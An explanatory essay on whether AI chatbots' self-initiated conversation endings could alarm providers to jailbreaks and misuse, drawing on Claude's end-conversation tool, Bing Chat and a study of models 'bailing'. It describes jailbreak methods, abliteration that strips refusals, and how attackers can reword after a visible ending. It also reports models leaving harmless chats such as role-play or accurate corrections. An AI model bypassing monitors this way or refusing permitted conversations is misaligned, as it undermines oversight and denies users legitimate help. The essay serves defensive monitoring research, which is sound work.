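# Could a model's own choice to end a conversation serve as an attack alarm?

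## What ending a conversation means and what an alarm must do

Some AI chatbots can end a conversation themselves. The model calls a tool (a software function), and the user can then send no more messages in that chat. Anthropic gave two of its Claude models this ability in August 2025. In *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), Anthropic says it developed the feature mainly as part of its work on AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral consideration. It adds that the feature has "broader relevance to model alignment and safeguards", which suggests a second possible use. If models tend to leave when people attack them, each ending could alert the provider (the company that runs the chatbot) to an attack. This use is still a proposal, and its value depends on how closely endings and attacks go together.

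In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot how to make a toxic gas at home. The model declines and offers to explain which household products are dangerous to mix. The user says the request is for a novel, and the model declines again. The user then pastes in a long text telling the model to play a character who has no rules, which also fails. After a fourth attempt, which includes insults, the model warns that it may close the chat. It does so after the fifth. The provider's log gains one line with the time, the account number and a note that the model ended the conversation.

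A security team reading that line learns little more than that the model called the tool. The line doesn't show what the user wanted or whether the model gave away something useful before ending the chat. There may not have been a conflict at all, since Claude also ends a chat when a user explicitly asks it to. The user may also still be active, because Anthropic lets users start a new chat at once or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Someone has to open the transcript to find out more.

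### Refusal, ending and blocking

In a refusal, the model declines a request but the conversation stays open. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025), a study of when models leave conversations, also counts evasions as refusals, such as steering the conversation away from what the user wanted.

An ending is the model's own act of closing the conversation. Experiments often record a model's choice to leave without letting it close the conversation. Ensign and colleagues offered models a way out and recorded whether they took it, but told them that the choice would not affect the current conversation. They call choosing to leave "bail", whether or not the conversation closes. Leaving is also distinct from refusing. A model can refuse for twenty turns and never leave, and Ensign and colleagues found models that bailed from requests they did not refuse.

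A block comes from a classifier, a separate model or component that scores text, or activity inside the main model, for signs of misuse. The main model takes no part in the decision. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5's inputs and outputs to keep it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page for customers whose requests were blocked, says the classifiers sometimes block legitimate work.

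Software logs can make these events harder to tell apart. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a response that a classifier cuts off in the developer interface is labeled "refusal", along with the policy category behind it. When the model itself refuses, the answer arrives as ordinary text with no label. An analyst who counts "refusal" entries is therefore counting classifier blocks, and needs another way to identify the model's own refusals from the text. Ensign and colleagues used another classifier for this. A block can also look like an ending from the outside, because the developer has to remove or rephrase the offending message, or clear the history, before the conversation can continue.

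### Jailbreak and misuse

A jailbreak is input designed to make a model produce what its developers trained it to withhold. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as an attack by the system's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Because this definition depends on the attack's purpose, a failed attempt is still a jailbreak. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, adds a test of success. The attacker transforms a harmful prompt that the model would normally refuse and submits the new version. The jailbreak succeeds if the response fulfils the malicious intent of the original prompt. A judge compares the response with the original because the transformation may have disguised what the attacker wanted.

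Before a team counts anything, it has to decide whether "attack" means an attempted jailbreak or a successful one, since the same ending can be a hit under one definition and a false alarm under the other. In the invented exchange, the user's jailbreak failed. An ending that follows a string of refusals marks an attack the model has so far withstood, but providers worry most about attacks that succeed. If a jailbreak works on the first try, there are no failed redirections to lead the model to end the conversation as a last resort. The signal can still be useful, because someone who fails in one chat may succeed in the next. Ensign and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tended to raise bail rates in two small open models even as they lowered refusals.

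Misuse is use of a model for harm or against the provider's rules, and it needs no jailbreak. A fraudster can ask for a polite letter requesting that customers confirm their account details. Because this looks like office work, the model writes the letter and has no reason to end the chat. Some misuse only breaks the provider's rules. Since November 12, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*, Anthropic has prohibited extreme and repeated cruelty to its models that serves no discernible purpose. A user who spends an hour tormenting Claude may now break the rules without seeking any forbidden content. If Claude ended that chat, the alarm would be correct for a team enforcing the whole policy but would distract a team looking for weapons queries.

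Jailbreaks without misuse are also common, because researchers and providers' own testers produce them in their work. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics and biology, then attacked them with eight known jailbreaks. All of the attacks got past the models that refused mathematics, but the answers they obtained were harmless. An alarm that responds to the form of a jailbreak would fire on this kind of research as well as on criminal attacks.

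### Counting the errors

Four quantities describe how well an alarm works. The base rate is the share of all conversations that are attacks. The detection rate, which papers usually call the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that set off the alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent conversations that set it off. Precision is the share of alarms that are set off by attacks.

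As an example with invented numbers, suppose a provider handles 10,000 conversations, 100 of which are attacks, and the alarm has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Attack | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 99 | 179 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,801 | 9,821 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detection rate (80 out of 100) and the false-positive rate (99 out of 9,900, or 1%) come from the columns. Precision comes from the top row, where 80 of the 179 alarms are real, or about 45%. So more than half of the alarms are false, even though only 1% of innocent conversations set one off. People who read "1% false positives" as "99% of alarms are real" are confusing the share of innocent conversations that raise an alarm with the share of alarms that are false.

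Bayes' rule gives the same result without the table:

precision = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With the numbers above, that is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0099), or 0.45 again. Dividing the true alarms by the false ones gives a version that is easier to reason with:

true alarms / false alarms = (detection rate / false-positive rate) × (base rate / (1 − base rate))

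The first factor depends on the alarm and the second on the traffic. The alarm in the example multiplies the odds of an attack by 80, so odds of 1 to 99 become 80 to 99. For an alarm to have an even chance of being real, the first factor would have to be 99, and it would have to rise roughly in proportion as attacks became rarer.

The base rate is also the number providers know least about. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that monitor language models, estimates that roughly 8% of real-world queries are malicious. At that base rate, the alarm in the example would have a precision of 87%, but at one attack per thousand conversations, its precision would be only 7%.

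The other two rates also vary, because a classifier usually produces a score and its operator picks the threshold above which the alarm fires. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but disturbs more innocent users. A small rise in false positives can bring a large rise in detection. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activity. Against one family of attacks on the model Llama-2, a detector caught 11% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at a rate of 7.6%. It is also hard to hit a target false-positive rate. With thresholds set to allow 5% false positives on a tidy collection of innocent prompts, the same detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of innocent prompts from real users, depending on the model.

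The model either ends a conversation or continues it, and when it ends one depends on its training and the provider's instructions. The provider can tell the model to end conversations more or less readily, but cannot adjust a numerical threshold to get a chosen false-positive rate, such as 1%.

### What the alarm is for

How much error a team can tolerate depends on what happens when the alarm fires. Stopping attacks immediately is the most demanding use. Every false alarm interrupts an innocent person, and every miss lets an attack continue. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a service with a million innocent conversations a day would interrupt 10,000 of them. The alarm must also fire before the model gives the dangerous answer. Ending a chat only briefly delays a user who can immediately open another.

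An alarm can be much less accurate and still be useful for choosing transcripts for human review. In the example, a reviewer would find 80 attacks in the 179 flagged conversations, compared with about two in 179 conversations chosen at random. Even at a precision of 7%, the alarm would be much better than random selection, as long as it doesn't flag more conversations than the team has time to read properly. Misses matter less than they do for an emergency stop, provided that other methods also select conversations for review.

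An alarm can also add to an account's risk score, a running estimate of how likely the account's owner is to be malicious. No single alarm has to be convincing, because evidence accumulates. Suppose that one account in a hundred belongs to an attacker, and that the alarm is as accurate for accounts as it was for conversations. Two alarms in separate chats would multiply the odds by 80 twice, raising them from 1 to 99 to about 65 to 1. That calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they seldom are. A novelist who writes gruesome scenes may set off the same false alarm every evening, and the score would climb towards certainty because of one repeated mistake. A high score can lead to a ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025.

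Finally, a provider can ignore individual alarms and watch the total. If attacks in the example doubled from 100 to 200, alarms would rise from 179 to 258, a visible jump even though most of the original alarms were false. The detection and false-positive rates can both be poor for this use, but they must hold steady, and with endings they may not. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the standing instructions that Anthropic publishes for two successive models. Those for Claude Fable 5 allowed the model to end a conversation after a single warning if a user mistreated it. Those for Fable 5.1 dropped the passage. When Willison asked about it, the newer model described a slower procedure of several redirections, then a warning, then an ending, and attributed it to instructions that Anthropic does not publish. A change of wording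 like this could change the number of endings even if attackers behaved the same way.

### The case for and against

A filter that checks one message at a time can miss a request that a user has split into innocent-looking pieces, but the model answering the last piece has the earlier ones in its context. A provider could get the same advantage by giving a classifier the whole conversation. Ensign and colleagues also warn that models that handle long contexts poorly may forget that the exit exists, which would weaken the signal in the conversations where a full reading helps most. The signal takes little extra computation to produce. Ensign and colleagues describe an exit tool as simple and inexpensive, whereas stopping after each reply to ask the model whether it wants to leave adds substantial computation. Reviewing the alarms still takes time, however. At ten minutes a transcript, the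 99 false alarms in the example would take a reviewer more than sixteen hours.

The main argument against using endings as an alarm is that Anthropic designed them for a different purpose, which affects when they happen. Claude is supposed to end a chat only as a last resort. This suits a feature that should almost never inconvenience a user, but it makes for a low detection rate. In *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter for the technology site The Decoder describes trying to provoke an ending, but the model kept chatting. A bigger problem is that Anthropic directs Claude not to use the tool when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The rule is sensible, because such a person may need someone to keep talking to. But it is close to the opposite of what an alarm should do, since a security team would badly want to hear about a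 user who seems about to hurt somebody.

The attacker also sees this alarm, whereas a classifier can raise a score without the attacker knowing. When Claude ends a chat, a notice on the screen reads "Claude has ended this chat", as a screenshot from Anthropic shows. The attacker learns which message went too far, and Claude's users can then go back, reword it and try again.

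## Bing Chat and Claude, two chatbots able to end conversations

Microsoft's Bing Chat, a chatbot that the company added to its search engine in 2023, could end conversations about two years before Claude could. Ensign and colleagues found that its reasons for doing so had no intentional link to the model's welfare. Sometimes an automated classifier triggered the closure. The model could also end the chat itself, because Microsoft apparently instructed it to do so whenever it was in "a confrontation, stress, or tension with the user", and to "disengage gracefully" from adversarial users. Both instructions come from texts that users posted online in 2023 as Bing's hidden prompt. One poster called their version "approximate but supposedly full", so the exact wording is uncertain.

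Bing Chat users saw only that the chat had closed, and they complained that this happened too often. One thread on a Microsoft forum was titled "Bing keeps ending my conversation for no freaking reason". Ensign and colleagues think this probably happened because Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial output. If so, many conversations ended because of what Microsoft didn't want its model to write, regardless of what the user was trying to do.

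A security team would have had a similar problem if its log recorded every closed conversation the same way. The invented numbers below show what happens when the same log entry can have several causes.

| Cause of the ending | Endings | Real attacks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Argument with the user | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Adversarial behavior | 100 | 70 | 70% |
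| All endings | 1,000 | 145 | 14.5% |

An analyst who knows why each chat ended can read the 100 chats in the third row and find 70 attacks, whereas 100 chats picked at random from the whole log would contain about 15. It is also hard to tell from the total whether attacks are rising or falling. If Microsoft made the classifier less sensitive, so that it closed 300 chats a day instead of 600, total endings would fall by 30% even if attackers behaved the same.

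Logging the classifier's closures separately is easy, since a different piece of software makes the decision, but the model's own reasons for ending a conversation are harder to separate. A user who fails with a jailbreak and then starts shouting at the chatbot is both adversarial and confrontational, and the model may not reliably report which of the two made it leave.

Bing's instruction about adversarial users was quite close to what an attack alarm needs, because the model could end a conversation without waiting for several redirections to fail. But this readiness also led to enough unexplained endings to annoy users. Anthropic designed Claude to end conversations much less readily.

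### The tests behind Claude's feature

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic carried out a preliminary welfare assessment that examined the preferences the model stated and those it showed in its behavior. Anthropic reports that the model had a "robust and consistent aversion to harm". This included an aversion to requests for sexual content involving minors and for information that would enable terrorism or other large-scale violence. The model strongly preferred not to engage with harmful tasks and showed apparent distress with real users who wanted harmful content. When testers let it end simulated conversations, it tended to end the harmful ones.

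This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use endings as an alarm, because a misuse team looks for the same kinds of request, but the evidence is thin. Anthropic's announcement gives no rates, so "a tendency to end harmful conversations" could describe a detection rate of 30% or of 90%. It also doesn't say how many harmless conversations the model ended, which is needed to calculate a false-positive rate. And the behavior appeared mainly when users persisted after Claude had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect them, so the evidence may not apply to an attacker who makes one careful request and leaves.

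### What each rule does to an alarm

Anthropic gave Claude a tool called "end_conversation". Ensign and colleagues recorded the tool's instructions as of July 2025, a month before the public announcement. Claude should use the tool only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the conversation, and never in cases of potential self-harm, suicide, mental health crisis or violent harm. It must explicitly warn the user first. If the user asked to end the conversation, they must also confirm that they understand the ending is permanent.

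Because Claude ends chats only as a last resort, the alarm comes late. Suppose each jailbreak attempt independently has a 10% chance of working, attackers stop once one works, and Claude ends the chat after five failures. The chance of five failures in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the other 41% of attackers succeed and leave without setting off the alarm. If Claude ended the chat after two failures, only 19% would succeed first. The alarm is least likely to catch the most skilled attackers. With a 30% chance per attempt, 83% succeed before the fifth failure.

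The delay is justified because it gives innocent people several chances to explain themselves or calm down. Ensign and colleagues cite Claude's tool as an example of one calibrated against ending conversations too readily. They add that the wording "only use as a last resort" may exclude important cases.

Endings at the user's request add benign triggers, which are alarms that fire as designed on something innocent, and these could easily outnumber all other alarms. If one chat in 100,000 ended because of abuse and one in 10,000 because a curious user asked Claude to end it, requested endings would be ten times as common. At most about 9% of alarms could then point to an attack, even if every abusive chat was one. Bing had the same problem, but here it is fairly easy to solve. The request and the confirmation are recognizable in the transcript, so a filter could remove most of these cases.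 A provider could also require the model to record a reason each time it ends a chat.

The blind spot around people at risk is harder to fix. Anthropic's announcement covers only imminent harm, but the tool instructions, as Ensign and colleagues summarize them, also cover potential violent harm, which makes the blind spot wider. A user might spend an hour trying to get a recipe for a toxic gas and then, just as Claude is about to close the chat, name a coworker they want to hurt. That makes the conversation much more worrying, but it also gives Claude a stronger reason to keep it open.

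Claude also has to judge when this exception applies. In testing, Opus 4 preferred to leave conversations when users asked for information that would enable mass violence, among other things, but a user who asks for that may also be about to hurt others. Claude could therefore end one chat and continue another at length after similar requests, depending on how serious the user sounds. A provider that wanted to catch threats of violence would need a separate detector, and its analysts couldn't assume a chat was safe because Claude hadn't ended it.

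The warning alerts the attacker before the provider receives anything. It lets an honest user who has become angry change course, which reduces false alarms, but it also lets an attacker stop in time or try something else. The warning could still be useful to a security team, because it comes before the ending and stays in the transcript even if the user backs off. But since Claude delivers it as ordinary text, a provider would have to search for it with a classifier, as it would for the model's refusals.

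Users can continue elsewhere after Claude ends a conversation, which affects how a provider should count endings. A user can edit an earlier message to create a new branch, and Claude may end that one too, so five endings could come from five attackers or from one person who keeps rewording the same message. Counting accounts as well as endings would show the difference. The user's next request also helps, because somebody who opens a new chat and asks for a cake recipe looks less suspicious than somebody who repeats the original request with a new cover story. A provider loses this information if it stores only the tool call.

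### Which models and products have it

Anthropic's 2025 announcement limited the feature to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in its "consumer chat interfaces". Claude can now end conversations on the Claude.ai chat service and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) and EconoTimes.

It is less clear which models have the feature. The instructions that Willison compared show that it continued beyond the two Opus models to Claude Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, Willison's only evidence was the model's own account.

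The products matter more for misuse. Developers and businesses also reach Claude through its API (an interface for other software), and other people use it through cloud companies or inside other firms' products. If endings exist only in Anthropic's own apps, an attacker who works through the API will never cause one, and the provider could learn nothing about that traffic from the absence of endings in the log.

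Some serious misuse probably wouldn't lead Claude to end conversations in the apps either. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. People doing this work have little reason to insult the model. If it refuses to write one article, they can ask for a blander one, so Claude may never reach the series of failed redirections that would justify ending the conversation as a last resort.

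### The policy of November 2026

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Anthropic announced this version of the policy on October 8, 2026, and it took effect on November 12. The clause is in a section on cruel and psychologically harmful conduct, alongside rules against promoting self-harm and bullying people.

Anthropic said the ban would apply only in "extreme cases", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. Its explanation of the change exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research, but these exemptions do not appear in the policy itself. Tech Times UK points out that Anthropic gave no precise threshold for when repeated behavior becomes prohibited cruelty. Claude therefore has to judge where that threshold lies, and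 two models could reasonably reach different answers.

The exemption for testing is also limited, because another part of the policy forbids users to bypass Anthropic's guardrails by jailbreaking without prior authorization. Two researchers might test Claude without asking Anthropic for permission, one by insulting it for an hour to study how its answers change, and the other by pasting in known jailbreaks to see which still work. The first is exempt from the cruelty rule, but the second has broken the rule on jailbreaks. If Claude ends both chats, the log records the same event for the exempt test and the violation, though neither researcher wants to hurt anyone.

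News reports differed on what happens to people who break the new rule. Kimmins (2026), in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*, presented the rule as a ban on users. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, wrote that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning anyone. Tech Times UK, citing The Verge, reported that Anthropic had not confirmed whether repeat offenders could lose their accounts.

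The cruelty clause in Anthropic's policy has no penalty of its own, which is probably what Sood had in mind. But near the beginning of the policy, Anthropic reserves the right to warn anyone it suspects of a violation, or to "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" their access. Cruelty to the models is now a violation, so it could lead to an account ban, but Tech Times UK and EconoTimes both report that ending the conversation remains Anthropic's primary way of enforcing the rule.

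That makes the ending a penalty as well as a possible signal, and the two uses conflict. If closing the chat is the penalty, Anthropic can regard the matter as dealt with and has no need to send anyone the transcript. However, the rule concerns sustained behavior, and a user can start a new chat as soon as the old one closes. Ten short chats in which the same user torments Claude might look like ten minor cases unless Anthropic counts endings by account. So the new rule gives the company a reason to keep the record that an alarm would need. Anthropic describes its detection and monitoring only in general terms in the policy.

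Anthropic's policy tells users that being blocked by one of its real-time safeguards "does not by itself indicate a violation". The policy doesn't mention endings, but a security team would be wise to treat them with the same caution, because a model can end a conversation for many reasons other than an attack.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

*Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Anthropic released no figures on how often Claude ends chats, either with the feature in 2025 or with the new policy. The article is from a little-known news site and doesn't establish whether a rate appears in one of the long technical reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. But the 2025 announcement certainly contains no rate. In it, Anthropic says only that "the vast majority of users" will not notice the feature, even when they discuss highly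 controversial issues.

The assurance would be true whether one user in a hundred or one in a million experienced an ending. On a service with 100 million users, that could mean a million people or a hundred. A small team could read the transcripts of a hundred users in a few days, but could never get through those of a million. The rates that Ensign and colleagues measured on real conversations can't replace the missing figure, because they come from other companies' open models with different instructions.

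After Claude ends a chat, users can send feedback, and Anthropic asks them to report any use of the feature that surprises them. These reports could reveal false alarms, but they would be a biased sample, since many innocent users will open a new chat instead of complaining, and attackers can complain too. Someone would still have to read a random sample of ended chats to estimate precision.

Anthropic doesn't say in either the announcement or the policy whether it already uses these endings to detect misuse. The remark about "broader relevance" to safeguards could reflect an existing alarm, a plan for one, or a general hope that the feature will be useful.

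### Other products with an exit

Ensign and colleagues describe another deployed system, Auren/Seren, a subscription service for personal growth built on Claude. Its model has an exit tool and can decide how long to block the user, up to a permanent ban. It tends to block users permanently only after abuse or serious violations of the terms of service. The survey's short list of deployed exits doesn't include ChatGPT or Gemini, but the list dates from August 2025 and may be out of date.

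Auren/Seren's blocks could make a more informative alarm than Claude's endings, because the length of a block gives some indication of how serious the model judged the behavior to be, while Claude either ends a conversation or doesn't. A provider could record the short blocks and send only the long ones to a reviewer, adjusting the cutoff much like a classifier's threshold. This would work only if longer blocks consistently went with worse behavior, and there is no published test of that. Mistakes would also harm users more than Claude's do, because a block applies to all of the user's chats and an innocent person can't just open another one.

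Ensign and colleagues mention research systems in which a model can stop early for reasons unrelated to the user. It may stop to avoid overthinking a problem, or to save computing time when an agent (a model carrying out a task through a series of actions) has already failed. If a provider used one tool for these purposes and for abusive chats, a failed programming job could produce the same log entry as an attack.

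## The 2025 study of when models leave

Ensign and colleagues counted how often models chose to leave across thousands of conversations. Their aim was to study the models' preferences, not to build an alarm. But if jailbreaks generally make models more likely to leave, as they did with two small models, exits could reveal attacks that counting refusals would miss.

### Three ways to offer an exit

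In the tool method, the model's standing instructions describe a function it can call if it would prefer to switch to a new conversation. In the string method, the instructions tell it to write SWITCHCONVERSATION instead, which also works for models not trained to use tools.

Ensign and colleagues call the inserted question the "bail prompt". It doesn't change the standing instructions. After each reply, the researchers add a temporary message in the user's place, saying that the conversation is pausing for a well-being check. The model answers with one symbol if it is happy to continue, and with another if it feels disrespected, upset or uncomfortable, or would simply prefer to switch. It can also write a journal entry explaining its choice. The researchers then delete the question and the answer and continue the conversation without them.

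The researchers wrote "switch" because they worried that "end the conversation" might discourage models from leaving. But when they tested that wording, it raised bail rates for some models and methods.

One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, didn't always understand that the exit tool had no effect on the current conversation. In one run it called the tool 13 times, concluded that its attempts had failed, and wrote the story the user had asked for. A provider that counted tool calls instead of conversations would have logged 13 alarms from one harmless request.

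### Leaving real conversations

Ensign and colleagues used two collections of real chats. WildChat holds a million conversations from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in exchange for their data. ShareGPT holds 95,000 ChatGPT conversations that people shared on a website. To save money, the researchers ran only three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2B and GLM-4-32B) and used only a quarter of WildChat. At every user message, the model read the conversation so far and wrote its own reply, and the researchers checked whether it chose to leave. A conversation counted as a bail if the model left at any point.

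Models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model, the method and the collection. Ensign and colleagues made two corrections and think the true range is nearer 0.06% to 7%.

One correction accounts for the models having read replies that another model wrote. To measure this effect, the researchers took replies by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to a set of test prompts and asked other models whether they wanted to leave after reading them. Some left up to four times as often as they did after their own replies. GPT-4 mostly gave the same one-line refusal, and other models often leave after reading it. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were varied and had a similar effect, so Ensign and colleagues still don't have a good explanation.

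The other correction is for misreadings of the inserted well-being check. Qwen2.5-7B chose to leave in 8,319 WildChat contexts, and in 1,852 of them (22%) it had misread the check. If a user had been asking for translations, the model treated the check as the next text to translate. If a user had asked for a summary but forgotten to attach the document, the model treated the check as the document.

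Asking Qwen to confirm its choice caught only three of the 1,852 errors when the model answered directly and 166 when it reasoned first. The researchers eventually filtered the errors out with a classifier that checked, for example, whether the user's latest message was a translation request. They don't consider this filter good enough for a real product.

The corrected range is rough. Dividing 32% by four gives 8%, and removing 22% of that leaves 6.2%. The published 7% seems to come from dividing by 1.22 instead, which removes slightly too little. More importantly, the correction applies the same two numbers to every figure, although a fourfold increase was the largest the researchers saw and 22% was the error rate of one model with one method. This probably makes many of the corrected figures too low.

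On a service with a million conversations a day, the corrected range would mean 600 to 70,000 exits a day. We can't tell how many of those would be attacks, because the researchers did not label the real conversations as attacks or innocent ones. Discouragingly, the conversations that models left included 3,614 with sexual content, 622 about hypnosis, and 728 about fish dying from farts. The fish conversations probably all came from one user, who alone would have set off hundreds of alarms.

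### BailBench

The real conversations were too repetitive for comparing many models, so Ensign and colleagues built a test set called BailBench. It has 163 categories, taken from situations in which Qwen had left and from an existing collection of harmful requests. The model DeepSeek R1 wrote ten prompts for each category, and the researchers checked them by hand. Of the 1,630 prompts, 1,460 are about harm. Each model answered each prompt ten times with each exit method.

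Most models rarely left. The median bail rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open ones. Even if a model at the open-model median had left only on harmful prompts, it would have left on just 4.4% of them (3.9% × 1,630 / 1,460). Leaving is therefore a poor way to detect a single harmful request, even though the researchers made the requests so blatant that some are, in their words, "comically evil". Someone who hides a harmful purpose would probably be even harder to catch.

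BailBench may understate how well the alarm would work, however, because every prompt is a single message. It has no abusive users and no users who keep asking after a refusal, the situations in which Claude is supposed to end a chat. The basic set has no jailbreaks either, so the researchers tested those separately.

### The jailbreak experiment

Ensign and colleagues collected jailbreaks that seemed to work on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models. They sent a jailbreak to the model, got a reply in which it agreed to play along, and put both messages before each BailBench prompt. They then measured how often the model refused and how often it left the conversation.

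Some of the jailbreaks reduced refusals. But the rate of no-refusal bails, in which the model chooses to leave without refusing, rose from between 0% and 2% to as much as 34%. If the 34% rate held for real attacks, a provider would get 340 alarms from every thousand jailbroken requests, all in cases where the model did not refuse.

The 34% is the highest rate for any combination of model, jailbreak and exit in the experiment. Qwen2.5-7B seemed unlikely to use the tool or the string except with a jailbreak called DeveloperMode. For that model, most of the signal came from the inserted question, which takes much more compute to run.

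How the researchers built the conversations may also have raised the rate. When a model refused a jailbreak, they made its output more random or wrote the beginning of its reply for it. The model's context then contained an agreement it would not normally have produced. This is a little like reading another model's replies, which had also made models more likely to leave.

A more serious gap is that the study included no innocent conversations in the style of a jailbreak. The researchers tested a few models on 59 neutral prompts from WildChat, but they used no jailbreaks and removed prompts that might give a model a reason to leave.

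| | Mostly harmful requests | Innocent requests |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | No-refusal bails in 0–2% of cases | Bails usually rare |
| Jailbreak | No-refusal bails in up to 34% of cases | Not tested |

The empty cell matters because an alarm has to tell attacks from innocent conversations that look like them. Suppose the model also ended the conversation after 34% of harmless requests that followed a jailbreak, such as a mathematics question from a researcher testing its defenses. An exit would then indicate that someone had used a jailbreak, but not whether they meant harm. If the rate were only 2%, each exit would make the odds of a harmful request 17 times higher. The experiment doesn't rule out either rate.

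### When multiplying two rates misleads

Ensign and colleagues could not observe no-refusal bails directly with the tool and the string. A model may call the tool and write nothing else, which leaves unclear whether it would have refused. For each prompt, they therefore measured how often the model refused when it had no exit and, separately, how often it left when it had one. They multiplied the share of non-refusals by the share of exits for each prompt, then averaged the results over all prompts.

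Suppose a model refuses a prompt in five out of ten runs when it has no way to leave, and leaves in five out of ten runs when it does. The calculation gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25% no-refusal bails. But the true figure is zero if the model leaves only when it would otherwise have refused, and 50% if it leaves only when it would otherwise have complied. Multiplying the rates gives the right answer only if leaving and refusing are independent, which is doubtful when both are responses to the same harmful request.

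Writing r for the refusal rate and b for the bail rate, the true share must lie between these limits:

max(0, b − r) ≤ no-refusal bails ≤ min(b, 1 − r)

The limits on the no-refusal bail rate are close together when the model rarely refuses. If a jailbreak cuts refusals to 5% and the model leaves 34% of the time, the rate must be between 29% and 34%. Without the jailbreak, the model might refuse 90% of the time and leave 10% of the time. The calculation then gives 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. This error therefore has fairly little effect on the high rates after successful jailbreaks, but it makes the low baseline they are compared with less certain.

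The limits also assume, perhaps wrongly, that offering the model an exit doesn't change how it answers. The inserted question avoids this problem because it comes after the model has replied.

### Removing refusals by editing the model

People who want an open model that rarely refuses can edit it instead of using a jailbreak. The method, known as abliteration, removes a pattern in the model's internal activity that is linked to refusing. Ensign and colleagues tested three edited versions of Qwen3-8B. No-refusal bails rose from 3% to as much as 31% when the exit was the tool or the string. When the exit was the inserted question, the bail rate fell in two of the three edited models.

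The calculation could account for some or all of the increase. If the original model refused 90% of the time and left 30% of the time, multiplying its non-refusal rate (0.1) by its leaving rate (0.3) would give 3%. If the edit removed every refusal but didn't change how often the model left, the result would rise to 30%.

The jailbreak result is open to the same objection, since the charts for that experiment also plot no-refusal bails. But Ensign and colleagues say that jailbreaks raised the bail rates themselves, and a model that started near the open-model median of 3.9% could not reach 34% just by refusing less.

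The researchers suspect that the bail rate fell with the inserted question because the prompts used to find the refusal pattern are often ones that models would also leave. Removing the pattern may therefore remove some of the tendency to leave. This matters little for catching people who use edited models, because they can run them on their own computers, where no provider receives an alarm. The experiment is more useful as a sign that leaving is partly separate from refusing. Across the models in the study, the refusal rate on BailBench also didn't seem to predict the bail rate, although the statistical tests were inconclusive.

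### Why models leave

Ensign and colleagues read through conversations that Qwen had left, using software that groups similar ones, and listed situations in which some models leave. Many of these situations would be useless to a security team looking for attacks.

| Situation | Example | Interest to a misuse team |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Planning to inflate a fake cryptocurrency and disappear with the money | High |
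| Offer to rescue the model | Asking for help to hack OpenAI's servers and free it | Possibly high |
| Harmless role-play | Alternating between a Victorian butler and a Californian surfer | None |
| Accurate correction | Pointing out a real mistake by the model | None |
| Disgust | Describing a six-month-old tuna sandwich in a lunchbox | None |
| Strong emotion | Asking for a very intense love letter | None |
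| Missing ability | Asking a text-only model for a picture of a bee | None |

Role-play is the most awkward of these for an attack alarm. The researchers suggest that models leave role-play conversations because many jailbreaks use role-play, which leads the models to treat any role-play as a possible attack. If so, the untested cell in the jailbreak experiment may not be close to zero. A user who writes an elaborate fantasy game with several characters could look much like an attacker to the model.

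In the correction cases, the user correctly points out the model's error. When the researchers asked Qwen why it had left, it answered that leaving would stop the user from relying on more false information. The emotional cases included ones as mild as a user saying they had writer's block. Ensign and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B sometimes confused itself with the user in these cases and explained that it wanted to leave because discussing its own "struggles" was too intense. Larger models also left emotional conversations. Models' own explanations for leaving can be unreliable.

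The list gives no frequencies, so we can't tell from it what share of exits would be innocent. But the causes go well beyond the abuse and harmful requests one would expect.

Models also stay in some dangerous conversations. The researchers looked for prompts that models refuse without leaving, and the most effective ones involved immediate danger to other people. In one, the user says they have planted a bomb in a crowded building and wants help covering up the evidence. The model refused but stayed because it could protect people by talking the user out of the attack. Claude's instructions tell it to stay in similar cases, but the models in this study stayed without such a rule.

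### Comparing the exits as sensors

Ensign and colleagues compared the three methods as ways to study models. The differences between the methods would also matter to a provider choosing one to detect attacks.

| | Tool | String | Inserted question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Very little | Very little | A check after every reply |
| False exits | Few | Few | 22% of Qwen's exits on WildChat |
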